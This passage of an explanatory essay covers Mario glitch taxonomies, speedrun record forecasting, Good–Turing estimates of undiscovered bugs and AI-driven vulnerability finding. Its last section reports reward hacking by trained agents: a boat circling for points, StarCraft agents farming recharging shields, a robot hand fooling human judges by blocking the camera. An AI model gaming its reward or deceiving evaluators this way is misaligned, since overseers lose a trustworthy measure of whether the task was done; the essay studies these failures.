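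Another 25 of the 72 are in two very broad categories, improper handling of exceptional conditions and correct but surprising behavior. In one of these glitches, the player manipulates the game's random numbers until Yoshi, who stands on the castle roof, steps onto a slope. When Mario then talks to him, Yoshi may run off the roof, disappear or crash the game. The programmers could have learned from the older games that odd situations have odd results, but not that they should check what happens when Mario talks to Yoshi on a slope.

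The result depends on how broad the categories are. If the test uses kingdoms instead, the older games contain precedents for 114 of the 115 glitches, all except the one with the mole. But at that level, a warning to expect problems with time and state covers most of what a game does.

The same test gives very different results for the earlier sequels. In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, 13 of 54 glitches (24 percent) belong to categories that *Super Mario Bros.* lacks. In *Super Mario World*, only 2 of 36 (6 percent) belong to categories that the previous two games lack. A catalog seems to work best when mostly the same people make a similar game. But players also learned to run their own programs in *Super Mario World*, so a familiar kind of mistake can still have consequences that nobody expects.

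The figure of 37 percent may be too high, because different people did the initial sorting. Forward classified the three older games and Io Limmer classified *Super Mario 64*. Hallett merged their categories, and the team discussed the result until everyone agreed, but some differences in how the two classified glitches may have remained. The check-then-use errors may be an example. None of the 122 older glitches are in this category, but about 18 would be if these errors had been as common in the older games as in *Super Mario 64*. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. Either the newer game was different, or Forward used another label for the same errors.

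The other label could be "failure to appropriately recheck condition", which sounds very similar and was used only for *Super Mario Bros. 3* and *Super Mario World*. Treating the two as one category would reduce the number of new glitches from 43 to 26. The two categories for missing or uninitialized values also overlap with "improper initialization", which has seven examples in the older games and one in *Super Mario 64*. Merging those as well would leave 19 new glitches, or 17 percent. These mergers are only a guess at what a single person would have done, but they show that less than half of the original figure may be reliable.

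In another respect, the test is too favorable to the catalog, because it assumes that the programmers of *Super Mario 64* could have read a list that fans took decades to compile. The arbitrary code execution in *Super Mario World*, for instance, became known more than 20 years after that game's release.

Forward and colleagues also made an informal comparison with *Super Mario Maker 2* (2019), in which players build levels in the style of the older games. Nintendo wrote new code for it, but according to the Super Mario Wiki, characters still pass through surfaces, and slopes still cause trouble. This shows only that games released 34 years apart go wrong in the same ways on the screen. The new code could be failing for new reasons, so the match may not be a successful prediction.

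### Symptoms and causes

Mario can get through a locked door by putting down a rabbit, through a wall by turning around, and onto a forbidden roof by jumping precisely. To a player these are the same sort of glitch, because each time Mario ends up somewhere he shouldn't be. Forward and colleagues put them in three categories, and a programmer would have to fix each one differently: the first by adding another check, the second by changing the direction of a push, and the third by rebuilding part of a level. Glitches that look unrelated can also share a cause. Mario can climb an invisible vine and walk on the sea because, in both cases, the code doesn't clear something it should.

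Most earlier catalogs of game bugs sort them by symptom. Chris Lewis, Jim Whitehead and Noah Wardrip-Fruin published the most influential one in 2010, based largely on online videos. They divided bugs by whether an observer can recognize them from a single moment of play or only by knowing what happened earlier. According to Forward and colleagues, Lewis and his coauthors did not speculate about causes.

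In *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games*, Backus (2025) instead describes the same work as dividing bugs into faults, errors and failures. In software engineering, a fault is the mistake in the program, an error is the incorrect state it produces, and a failure is what the user notices. For the 128 lives in *Super Mario Bros.*, the likely fault is a counter that is too small, the error is a negative number of lives, and the failure is an early game over. Both descriptions could be right if Lewis and colleagues explained these terms and then classified only the failures. Later researchers who extended their work treat it as a list of things players can see.

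Wilma Bainbridge and William Sims Bainbridge tried to sort glitches by cause in 2007. They collected 751 glitches from 155 games, many more games than the Mario study covers, and assigned a cause to 580 of the glitches. But their ten categories are coarse. One is "bad code", which doesn't identify the programmer's mistake.

A list of symptoms is useful to testers, who can look for a symptom without knowing its cause, for example by having a program report whenever a character leaves the map. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) mentions an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged an open-source Mario game so that Mario could walk through an enemy unharmed. A known symptom like this gives a testing tool something definite to look for. Programmers who want to avoid such mistakes need to know their causes.

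Sorting by symptom also allows the classification to include cases where the code has no mistake. Butt and colleagues include games that are too easy, too hard or impossible to win. In *The Political Machine*, a game about election campaigns, the program played well, but players who got as far as George Washington couldn't enjoy the game because he won every state.

### New sources, new categories

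Researchers who have applied an existing list of symptoms to a new source of bugs have repeatedly had to extend it. In *We’ll Fix It in Post*, Truelove, Santana de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) tried to sort 12,122 bug fixes from the update notes of 30 popular games into 11 types from Lewis and colleagues. They had to add nine more, including crashes, sound problems and camera problems. They argue that the original list missed subtle bugs because it came from videos and complaints, and players don't film bugs they can't see.

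Butt and colleagues then examined 436 sources and derived 63 categories from 189 of them. Of those 189, 78 were academic and the rest were mainly developers' accounts, articles and videos. Only one of the selected academic papers dealt with sound, but developers' accounts of their own projects described many sound bugs. The team checked the categories with a survey of players and professionals, and their published data, *VGBT* (2025), contain 168 responses.

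The growth from 11 types to 63 comes partly from finer division, so it does not mean that most game bugs are unprecedented. Still, each list left out whole areas that another source made obvious. Testers who planned their work from the earlier list, for example, would have had no reason to check the game's sound.

In *Know Your Bugs*, Coppola, Fulcini and Strada (2024) reviewed 29 sources on automated game testing and also found uneven coverage. They set aside standard definitions of software bugs, which focus on flaws in code, and derived 26 types of issue from the sources. Eight sources discuss faulty rendering, such as missing textures. Just one discusses unintended paths to a goal, and one discusses features that players can exploit. Speedrunners are mainly interested in these last two types, but researchers who build testing tools have paid them little attention.

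Forward and colleagues argue that some types of glitch appear in every classification scheme. They match their "bad boundary definition" with Lewis and colleagues' "invalid position" and the Bainbridges' "model discrepancy", and take this as a sign that the weakness is common to games in general. The match is weaker than it seems, because an invalid position is a symptom that can result from a badly built level, an outdated check or a push in the wrong direction.

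Truelove and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity. One update to *Black Desert Online* fixed a bug that stopped players from running left or right while transformed into an "immortal persimmon knight". The bug could count as a problem with position or with action. They chose action because their rule was to give each bug one label, based on its main effect.

### Who was looking

Forward and colleagues also gave nearly every glitch in the Mario study a single label. They allowed themselves more than one, but used the option so rarely that they dropped it in at least one case. A single label suits a simple glitch better than the Minus World, which depends on a combination of several mistakes that one label hides.

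The team also worked without source code, choosing to infer the causes from what they saw even though reconstructed code was available for some of the games. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games, but lacked the skill to perform the glitches in *Super Mario 64* and relied on videos. Their inferences are mostly sensible, but reading the code can change a diagnosis, as it did for the pipes that lead to the Minus World.

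Even experts who have the code can disagree about individual bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months. They checked a sample of 100 by hand and rejected 12 as incorrect. An AI agent with access to each project's history rejected 17 of the same 100, including only six of the 12 that the researchers had rejected.

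Their main experiment bears on whether old bugs predict new ones. They gave ten AI models the code from before the fixes and asked them to find bugs. The most successful run found 20.8 percent of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. At most 8.1 percent of any model's reports matched a fix, but a panel of AI judges accepted 84 percent of the unmatched reports as real bugs. The panel's verdicts largely agreed with a human's.

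The models reported different kinds of problems from those the maintainers fixed. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19 percent of the models' reports and 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a type of input the program was supposed to accept made up 8 percent of the reports and 18 percent of the fixes. Even within a single type of bug, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers also choose what to repair, so their fixes do not include everything they noticed.

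The Super Mario Wiki is similarly biased toward what its contributors look for, such as ways to pass through walls or skip levels. *Super Mario 64* has attracted unusually persistent investigators, which may account for some of its 115 entries. A catalog of their discoveries is probably a better guide to what speedrunners will find next than to what someone with different tools or aims would find in the same game.

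## How fast exploits are found: 1,731 speedrun records

Speedrun records are dated, and a new glitch often leads to a new record, so the dates provide some evidence of how long people searched for a glitch, which glitch catalogs rarely include. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) uses these dates to study how records improve and whether past improvements can predict later ones.

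Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records by October 14, 2022. That left 25 categories and 1,731 records. This choice favors games in which players kept finding improvements, since a game whose players found one good route and then got stuck would never reach 50 records. They got much the same results with 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games, but those categories also had to have at least 50 records.

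### A formula for shrinking improvements

Early records in a category tend to fall by a lot and later ones by very little. For a single category, Erdil and Sevilla describe the pattern as

log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = α + β × log t + εₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The number of records so far |
| Rₜ | The time of record number t |
| Rₜ₊₁ | The time of the next record, which is always shorter |
| α | A number that sets the size of the first improvement |
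| β | A number that sets how quickly improvements shrink |
| εₜ | A random error, which follows a bell curve |

The inner logarithm converts the ratio of the old record to the new one into an approximate percentage. If the old record is 1.01 times the new one, the logarithm is about 0.01, or 1 percent. Without the error term, the formula sets this logarithm equal to e^α × t^β, which is a power law. Each category has its own α and β, but the model assumes that all the α values come from one bell curve and all the β values from another. The estimates for a category with only a few records can therefore use information from the other categories.

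Erdil and Sevilla estimate from the first ten records in each category that α averages −2.029 and β averages −1.297. After the first record, t and t^β are both 1, so the logarithm of the ratio is e^−2.029, or 0.131. The second record is then about 12 percent faster than the first. After the tenth record, t^β is 10^−1.297, or about a twentieth, so the next record is 0.7 percent faster. Each time the number of records doubles, the typical next improvement shrinks to about 41 percent of its earlier size.

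The same formula gives 0.08 percent after the fiftieth record, but that figure is extrapolated from ten records. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the first fifty records, they got averages of −2.484 and −0.934, and improvements that shrink more slowly.

| Records so far | Typical next improvement, from the first 10 records | From the first 50 records | Time saved on a one-hour record |
|---|---|---|---|
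| 1 | 12% | 8% | 7 min 24 s or 4 min 48 s |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 24 s or 35 s |
| 50 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 3 s or 8 s |

For the fiftieth record, the second estimate is better because it uses data from that part of the history. Under either estimate, improvements vary widely, with 95 percent falling between about a seventh of the typical value and seven times it. After ten records, this range is 0.13 to 7 percent.

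The two estimates also differ on whether records have a limit. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and the first estimate implies that records level off at about 60 percent of the first record's time. If β is −1 or above, the formula has records falling toward zero, which is impossible in a real game, though a typical category would need about 500 records to halve its first time. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that their data cannot settle whether records have a limit, because the estimated β values for individual categories cluster around −1. The formula can therefore fit fifty records well and still be weak evidence about how many improvements remain.

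### How well the formula forecasts

To test the formula, Erdil and Sevilla used the first ten records in each category to forecast the size of each of the 1,481 later improvements. They compared these forecasts with a baseline that always predicts no improvement, and with two methods that could use every record before the one being forecast.

| Method | Average error | Error when large misses count more |
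|---|---|---|
| Always predict no improvement | 0.768% | 3.332% |
| Formula with information shared between categories | 0.591% | 3.203% |
| Formula fitted to one category at a time | 0.615% | 3.221% |
| Weighted average of recent improvements | 0.678% | 3.319% |

The shared formula reduces the average error by 23 percent compared with a baseline that predicts no improvement. It reduces a measure that squares errors, which gives large misses more weight, by only 4 percent. Both gains are less impressive than they look, because every item in this test was a new record and the baseline was certain to be wrong. A method could beat it by predicting any improvement less than twice the real one. Erdil and Sevilla write that their formula beats the baseline in almost every case, but the caption that should give the percentage still has a placeholder "X".

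The other test is fairer because it involves predicting the record eight weeks ahead, when it may not have changed. The prediction combines the formula for one category with a simple model of the time between records. Its error was 3.17 percent, a useful improvement on the 3.99 percent error from predicting no change.

It is less useful to someone worried about surprises. A few very large improvements cause most of the squared error, and every method had trouble predicting them. Many of these improvements came early in a category's history. When the forecasts begin after the twentieth record instead of the tenth, the baseline's squared error falls from 3.3 to 1.3 percent.

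Some categories also have what Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks, in which slow progress suddenly becomes fast. A newly discovered shortcut could easily cause one. The formula has no term for these breaks, which they left to future work. They had tried models in which a category switches between hidden phases, but these did no better than the simple formula. Only a few of the 25 categories have a visible break and none seems to have two, so there was little data for fitting such models.

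Erdil and Sevilla studied games mainly to forecast progress in AI, where each series of results is much shorter. They applied a similar formula to results up to November 2021 on 435 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. For the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, the formula cut the squared error from 24.0 to 16.9 percent. Improvements shrank more slowly than in speedruns, with β at about −0.57. Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, adds in its summary, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, that about one in fifty improvements should be more than ten times larger than recent ones. This is a rough estimate of how often jumps occur and doesn't predict when the next one will come.

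### Why records keep coming

The time between records is further evidence about how people search. Suppose each attempt were an independent draw from one fixed set of possible times. If the record was in the fastest 10 percent of that set, players would need about ten more attempts to beat it. The new record would be in the fastest 5 percent on average, so beating it would take about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that under these conditions, each record takes about 2.7 times as many attempts as the one before. After ten more records, players would need about 22,000 times as many attempts to set a new one.

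Real records arrive at a fairly steady pace, or slow down only gradually. Either players make exponentially more attempts or, much more plausibly, the attempts keep getting better. Players practice, copy each other's routes and add new tricks. One theory from the study of economic growth counts combinations. Ten tricks can make 1,024 sets, and an eleventh doubles that number. Erdil and Sevilla are skeptical of applying this theory here, because a theory that lets the number of attempts grow at any rate can fit almost any history of records.

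### Discovery and execution

A player can set a new record by finding a new exploit, performing an old one more accurately, or just avoiding a mistake. *Super Mario Bros.* has records of all three kinds.

| Date | Time | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5:00.355 | A wrong warp and a wall jump |
| June 2014 | 4:57.693 | The first use of a glitch involving an enemy called Bullet Bill |
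| April 2016 | 4:57.260 | The best tricks then in use, all in one run |
| October 2016 | 4:56.878 | A trick at the flagpole that people had thought only tools could perform |
| September 2018 | 4:55.913 | A way through a wall to reach a warp zone sooner |
| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | A faster wrong warp, which another player had proposed in 2018 |
| October 2026 | 4:54.299 | More precise play in the last level |

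The speedrunner darbian set out to make a "perfect" run in 2016, and after the April record he said he had reached his potential. His idea of perfection depended on which tricks he knew. Five months after that record, sockfolder published the practical method for the flagpole trick, and darbian soon set a faster record.

A record can also come years after the discovery behind it. Players knew about the faster wrong warp for five years before anyone used it in a record, because they thought it was too difficult without tools. Some discoveries never affect the time. In most levels, the game moves Mario to the next level only at fixed intervals of 21 frames, about a third of a second. Players compare this to a bus that leaves on schedule, because a trick that saves ten frames doesn't improve the time if Mario still has to wait for the same departure.

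By September 2023, the record run finished every level before the last in the earliest possible 21-frame window. The 21-frame rule does not matter in the last level. On October 31, 2026, the speedrunner Niftski set the current record of 4:54.299. Velasco (2026) reports in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* that this was two frames slower than a perfect run. A perfect run would match 4:54.265, the best tool-assisted time under the rules and timing that human players use. Another tool-assisted run took 4:54.032, but its author pressed left and right together, which an ordinary controller does not allow.

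The tool-assisted run of 4:54.265 dates from April 2019 and was only one frame faster than the previous best. Tool-assisted players have saved nothing since, while human players have saved more than a second and a half since September 2018. At least six of the human records were set between October 2025 and October 2026. These probably came almost entirely from more accurate play, yet a study of records would count them the same way as six new glitches.

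Tool-assisted records would measure discovery better, because the people who make them can perform any trick they know. But in a game like this, the records improve too rarely to support a formula of the same kind. They also show only the best combination of known tricks, so a new glitch could make the current "perfect" time obsolete in a day.

### A barrier that took years

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier blocks a bridge to the final part of the game. Players had been trying to get past it for about five years, and there was a bounty of at least $800 for the trick, which they called Barrier Skip. In August 2016, a player called Girtana1 posted a video of Link standing on the other side. According to Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible*, the video left out the moment of crossing. The community had seen many fakes and was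 so suspicious that Girtana1 took the video down. Another player, LinkOscuro, then also got through.

LinkOscuro used the high-definition remake of the game, where a recently discovered glitch could make Link move extremely fast. Some earlier searches may have had little chance of success because players did not yet have this trick, which the solution required. When the solution worked, nobody understood exactly why.

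In April 2017 Girtana1 crossed the barrier again, this time with software recording every button press. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reported that players had worked out a fairly reliable method by the next day. That was eight months after the first crossing, and much of the delay came from having no record of what the player had done.

*Speedrunners replicate 'Barrier Skip' glitch in The Legend of Zelda* (rawmeatcowboy, 2019) reported in July 2019 that players had finally skipped the barrier in the original GameCube version. Link cannot reach the necessary speed in that version. Kotaku Australia explains that players instead found a way to fire unlimited arrows, which fill the game's memory until it removes other objects, including the barrier. This fault differs from the one in the remake, although a player would see the same result.

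At first the community underestimated the skip. In August 2016, when the record was 3:45:06, Kotaku put the likely saving at about five minutes. By the time players had a reliable method, the record was about three hours. Eleven months later, in March 2018, further discoveries that built on the skip had brought it down to 1:03:30, a fall of almost two thirds. A formula that predicts a late improvement of a fraction of a percent would have given no hint of this break in the trend.

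### A jump that nobody has repeated

Some glitches have never been reproduced. In 2013 the speedrunner DOTA_Teabag was playing a level of *Super Mario 64* when Mario suddenly shot up to a higher platform. The cosmic-ray theory was proposed to explain this event. Nintendo Life's *a rogue space particle could be responsible* (2021) reports that pannenkoek2012, a leading investigator of the game, offered $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce the "upwarp", as players call it. Nobody has claimed the prize.

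Changing one bit of the number that stores Mario's height produces the same jump. This is good evidence that a flipped bit caused the original jump, but it does not show what flipped the bit. In *Cosmic Ray(?) Bit Flip*, a thread on a mailing list about system safety, one contributor objects that a cosmic ray is an assumption "well beyond any evidence". The contributor argues that impurities in the chip would be a more likely source of such an error at sea level. Faulty hardware or electrical interference could also have flipped the bit.

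An unknown sequence of button presses could also be the cause, though years of failed attempts and a cash prize make that less likely. People searching from the outside can't easily tell a glitch with a purely physical cause from one like Barrier Skip in 2015, when people had also been failing for years.

### A remake broken within days

Nintendo's remake of *Ocarina of Time* came out in the first week of November 2026. By November 8, *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* (Kotzer, 2026) had described players launching Link into the air from inside open treasure chests and keeping him afloat by switching items. *Speedrunners Didn't Take Long To Find New Ways To Break Ocarina Of Time* (Norman, 2026) reported much the same a day later.

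Thousands of people started looking for exploits in the remake at once, many with years of practice on the original, so the speed doesn't prove that the remake had more mistakes than older games. They knew which tricks to try first, and at least one classic technique seemed to work again. They also had an obvious place to look for new tricks, because the remake lets Link jump whenever the player wants. Designers had built the original world for him to jump only when he ran off an edge.

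In October 2026, less than a month before the remake came out, players of the 1998 game discovered that using a bottled item at the right moment could change how much damage an attack did. GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda* reports that this lets them defeat two major bosses without the weapons they normally need. Within a few weeks, the same community had found this glitch after 28 years and others in the remake after a day or two. We can infer little from a program's age about which exploits remain unless we also know who has been searching, and how.

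Unlike the original cartridge, the remake also changed while people were searching it for exploits. My Nintendo News' *Zelda* (2026) reported on a late November update whose official notes mentioned a broken quest and some unspecified fixes. According to Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026), the unspecified fixes removed several of the most useful glitches and made every existing record impossible to match. The site later said the update had removed about 80 percent of the tricks runners relied on, but its coverage was openly angry and did not explain the figure.

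Another update on December 1 removed more exploits. Players had found a way to leave a minigame early and used it to set up a second glitch that skipped most of a dungeon. Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026) reports that Nintendo stopped both by reducing the distance at which a shopkeeper responds to Link. One repair can remove several exploits that share a cause. A slowdown in records may therefore reflect the developer's patches, and a formula in which times only fall cannot describe a game whose shortcuts are being removed.

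### Estimating what nobody has found

The Good–Turing estimate is a standard method for part of the problem of working out how much remains undiscovered. Alan Turing devised it while codebreaking in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses how often people have seen each thing so far. If most discoveries are repeats, the search is probably close to exhausting what it can easily find. If many things have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all.

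Suppose testers play a game separately and send in 100 glitch reports, and 12 of the glitches appear in only one report each. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new glitch is the number of glitches reported only once divided by the total number of reports, or 12 percent.

This works because 12 of the 100 reports would have been new to someone who had read the other 99, since each mentions a glitch that no other report does. The next report is in nearly the same position as any one of these 100, so its chance of being new should be about 12 in 100. With so few reports, the true figure could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

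The estimate gives the chance that the next report will contain a new glitch, not the number of glitches that remain. A 12 percent chance could come from 12 undiscovered glitches that each turn up in 1 percent of reports, or from 1,200 that each turn up in 0.01 percent. In the second case, people would keep finding new glitches for much longer. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, since a new glitch could make a tree flicker or let a player rewrite the program.

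Marcel Böhme brought this method to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a fuzzer's inputs like an ecologist's samples and the paths they take through the program like species. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 paths have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. This estimate is useful even when the fuzzer has found no bugs. If every undiscovered bug lies on a path the fuzzer hasn't taken, the next input is no more likely to hit one than to take a new path. Testers call the chance of hitting an undiscovered bug the residual risk, and they can stop when it is low enough.

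Nobody can do this calculation with the Super Mario Wiki's list of glitches, because it depends on how often different players found the same glitch, and the wiki describes each glitch only once. Counting videos or forum posts would not help much, since most people who perform a famous glitch learned it from somebody else. A proper count would need independent players who report everything they find before reading what others found. Even then, an event like the upwarp would distort the estimate, because it would count as a glitch seen once, and so as a sign of more glitches left to find, although it may have had nothing to do with the program.

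### When the searcher changes

The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that the next report comes from the same kind of search as the earlier ones. This is often false even for fuzzers, because many of them build on their earlier results and get better at reaching certain parts of a program. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the usual estimates are substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted them might need to run the test many times longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

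People change their methods more abruptly. New ways of pressing buttons in *Tetris* took players to levels with bugs that had been out of reach for decades. In *Ocarina of Time*, a player noticed in October 2019 that the boomerang could end up holding the wrong object when Link changed rooms. This glitch became the basis of a much faster run, but players had seen something similar as early as 2007. According to the notes to a run on TASVideos, the difference after those 12 years was the community's tools. Counting reports in 2010 would have shown only how likely players were to find another glitch with the tools they had then.

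Forward and colleagues note that glitch hunters seldom use symbolic execution, in which a tool treats the game's inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead to a particular line of code. The technique may not be practical for a whole game, but if it became so, it could find glitches that millions of hours of play had missed.

The largest recent test of the assumption comes from ordinary software. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker might use, had been recorded since the start of the year, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security reported in October that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company attributes the volume to language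 models.

A forecast for 2026 based on the pace of discovery in 2025 would have been wrong by more than a factor of two. The totals are not enough to determine exactly why. AI may have let people do far more searching of the same kind, or it may find kinds of flaws that people and older tools missed. Some of the flaws must also be in new code, which nobody could have searched a year earlier. Only the discovery of new kinds of flaws would clearly break the assumption behind Good–Turing, because more searching of the same kind just finds the remaining flaws sooner.

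A smaller case separates these explanations better. Glenn Fiedler writes networking code that many games use to connect players. *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* (Takahashi, July 2026) reported that he had gone through this code with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Between 11 one night and 6 the next morning, the model exposed serious security flaws in ten-year-old libraries that he had believed "were completely secure". The code was public and in wide use, and Fiedler had been a firm skeptic of AI. Because a new searcher found the flaws in old code, the result is hard to attribute to recent mistakes. It is still only one programmer's account, and a careful human reviewer might have found some of the same flaws in a week.

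Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, according to Clubic, so the new flaws do not seem to be mostly harmless. If that share holds, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

An AI system can also make a search look more complete than it is. In the study by Paina and colleagues, repeated runs of one model agreed with each other far more than with the maintainers. If those runs were pooled, few bugs would be reported only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be low. That would be accurate for another run of the same model, which would find little new, but it would be almost no help in predicting what the maintainers would find.

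A developer can't account for a tool that doesn't exist yet, but can measure how different each new tool is when it arrives. Suppose the 100 reports in the earlier example came from human players, who had about a 12 percent chance of finding something new. The developer lets a new AI tool search the same version of the game and compares its first 50 distinct finds with the players' list. If 20 of them aren't on the list, 40 percent of the tool's finds are new to the developer, and the 12 percent figure applies only to the players.

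## Trained agents that exploit games and simulators

Unlike human players who look for glitches on purpose, agents trained by reinforcement learning find them without any such aim. Researchers may not notice until they watch the agent play, because its score can seem fine. Most of the experiments in this section are between two and ten years old, and most of their agents learned a single game from scratch. These agents are simpler than the language model agents of 2026, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

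### How training finds exploits

The robot arm that flipped a Lego block was trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a reward, a number that researchers use to measure success. The agent first acts more or less at random. Over many attempts, often millions, a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely.

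This process does not distinguish clever moves from glitches. If some random actions push a character through a wall and the score goes up, the algorithm makes those actions slightly more likely. The agent then goes through the wall more often, and each success strengthens the habit. The agent can learn this without any notion that walls should be solid. The Antithesis fuzzer also kept whatever scored well in *Tetris*, but it stored game positions rather than learning habits that an agent can use in new situations, as reinforcement learning does.

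The same process can produce surprises that researchers welcome. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues put this move at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and say that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. There is little doubt in Go, because the rules define winning completely and the researchers wanted a program that wins.

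Most tasks are harder to define. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the resulting failures by where the fault lies. A reward flaw is a fault in what researchers score, so an agent can score high without doing the task. An environment flaw is a fault in the world or software around the task, which lets the agent succeed in a way the designers meant to prevent. Researchers usually fix a reward flaw by changing the score, and an environment flaw by changing the program.

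### Points that never run out

The best-known reward flaw comes from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress toward the finish. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed a high-scoring boat would also race well.

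The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was still about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

For example, on a hypothetical course with 100 targets worth 10 points each, a boat that hits them all and finishes gets 1,000 points. If three of the targets reappear every three seconds, a boat that circles them for two minutes makes 40 loops and gets 1,200 points. Dharna and colleagues argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets had been laid out differently. The researchers could not have found the problem by examining the reward alone.

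Mario players exploit a similar omission when they collect unlimited coins by repeatedly destroying Bowser's fire. Neither game limits how often the same source can give a reward. The lagoon would not help a speedrunner, however, because the boat never finishes the race.

Agents found another renewable source of points in *StarCraft II*, a war game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, released in 2019, uses small battles from the game to test whether separately controlled soldiers can learn to cooperate. Its designers rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's health or shields. But the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recharge over time. One of the designers, Mikayel Samvelyan, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared enemies they could have killed, let their shields recharge, and then damaged them again. The designers had assumed that more damage meant the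 agents were closer to winning, but that isn't true when enemies can recover.

A mathematical result from 1999 by Andrew Ng and colleagues offers a way to avoid both loops. It concerns shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for steps on the way to a goal. These can change which behavior scores best, but not if they are "potential-based". To make them so, the designer gives each state a number, Φ, that measures how promising it is, and rewards the agent for changes in that number:

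extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. If γ is 1, an agent that returns to where it started gains nothing, because every rise in Φ is offset by an equal fall. In the boat race, Φ could be the distance covered along the course, so a full circle would earn zero. In *StarCraft II*, Φ could be the damage enemies currently have, so agents would lose points while shields recharged and could only earn the same points back.

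This protects against loops in the extra rewards, but the main reward still has to be right and frequent enough to learn from. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987, winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of going deeper.

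### New pictures and misleading views

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything important. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. The program stored reduced screen images and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

The agent soon left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, which had animated flowers, moving water and people walking around. Suppose the water has 8 patterns, the flowers have 4, and each of two people can stand in 20 places. The agent can then see 8 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 different screens without going anywhere. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

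The false assumption was that a new picture meant a new place. The programmers of *Super Mario Bros.* made a similar assumption when they treated a block under Mario's foot as proof that he was standing on the ground. But their mistake was in the game itself. *Pokémon Red* was working correctly when the agent stopped to watch the flowers, so even a complete list of the game's glitches would not have included this problem.

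Whidden's agent had run into a version of the "noisy TV" problem, which researchers had been writing about since at least 2019. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the picture never repeats. A list of earlier AI failures might have helped Whidden anticipate this.

Human judges can also introduce flaws into a reward. In a 2017 experiment, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers had assumed that one view was enough, and they fixed the problem by adding visual cues that showed depth. *Wind Waker* players doubted similar evidence, a video that showed Link past the barrier but not how he got there.

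### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, nobody scored and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

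In early versions, the space had no boundaries. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and so always won. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's announcement, the hiders ran away with a box, but only "in rare cases". Both accounts could be right if agents seldom learned the trick but it always worked when they did.

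The designers had assumed that the players would stay near the objects, much as the programmers of *Super Mario 64* assumed that Mario would stay near the center of the map. The designers responded by adding walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-meter square. These fixes changed both the environment and the reward, which is one reason Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two categories fuzzy.

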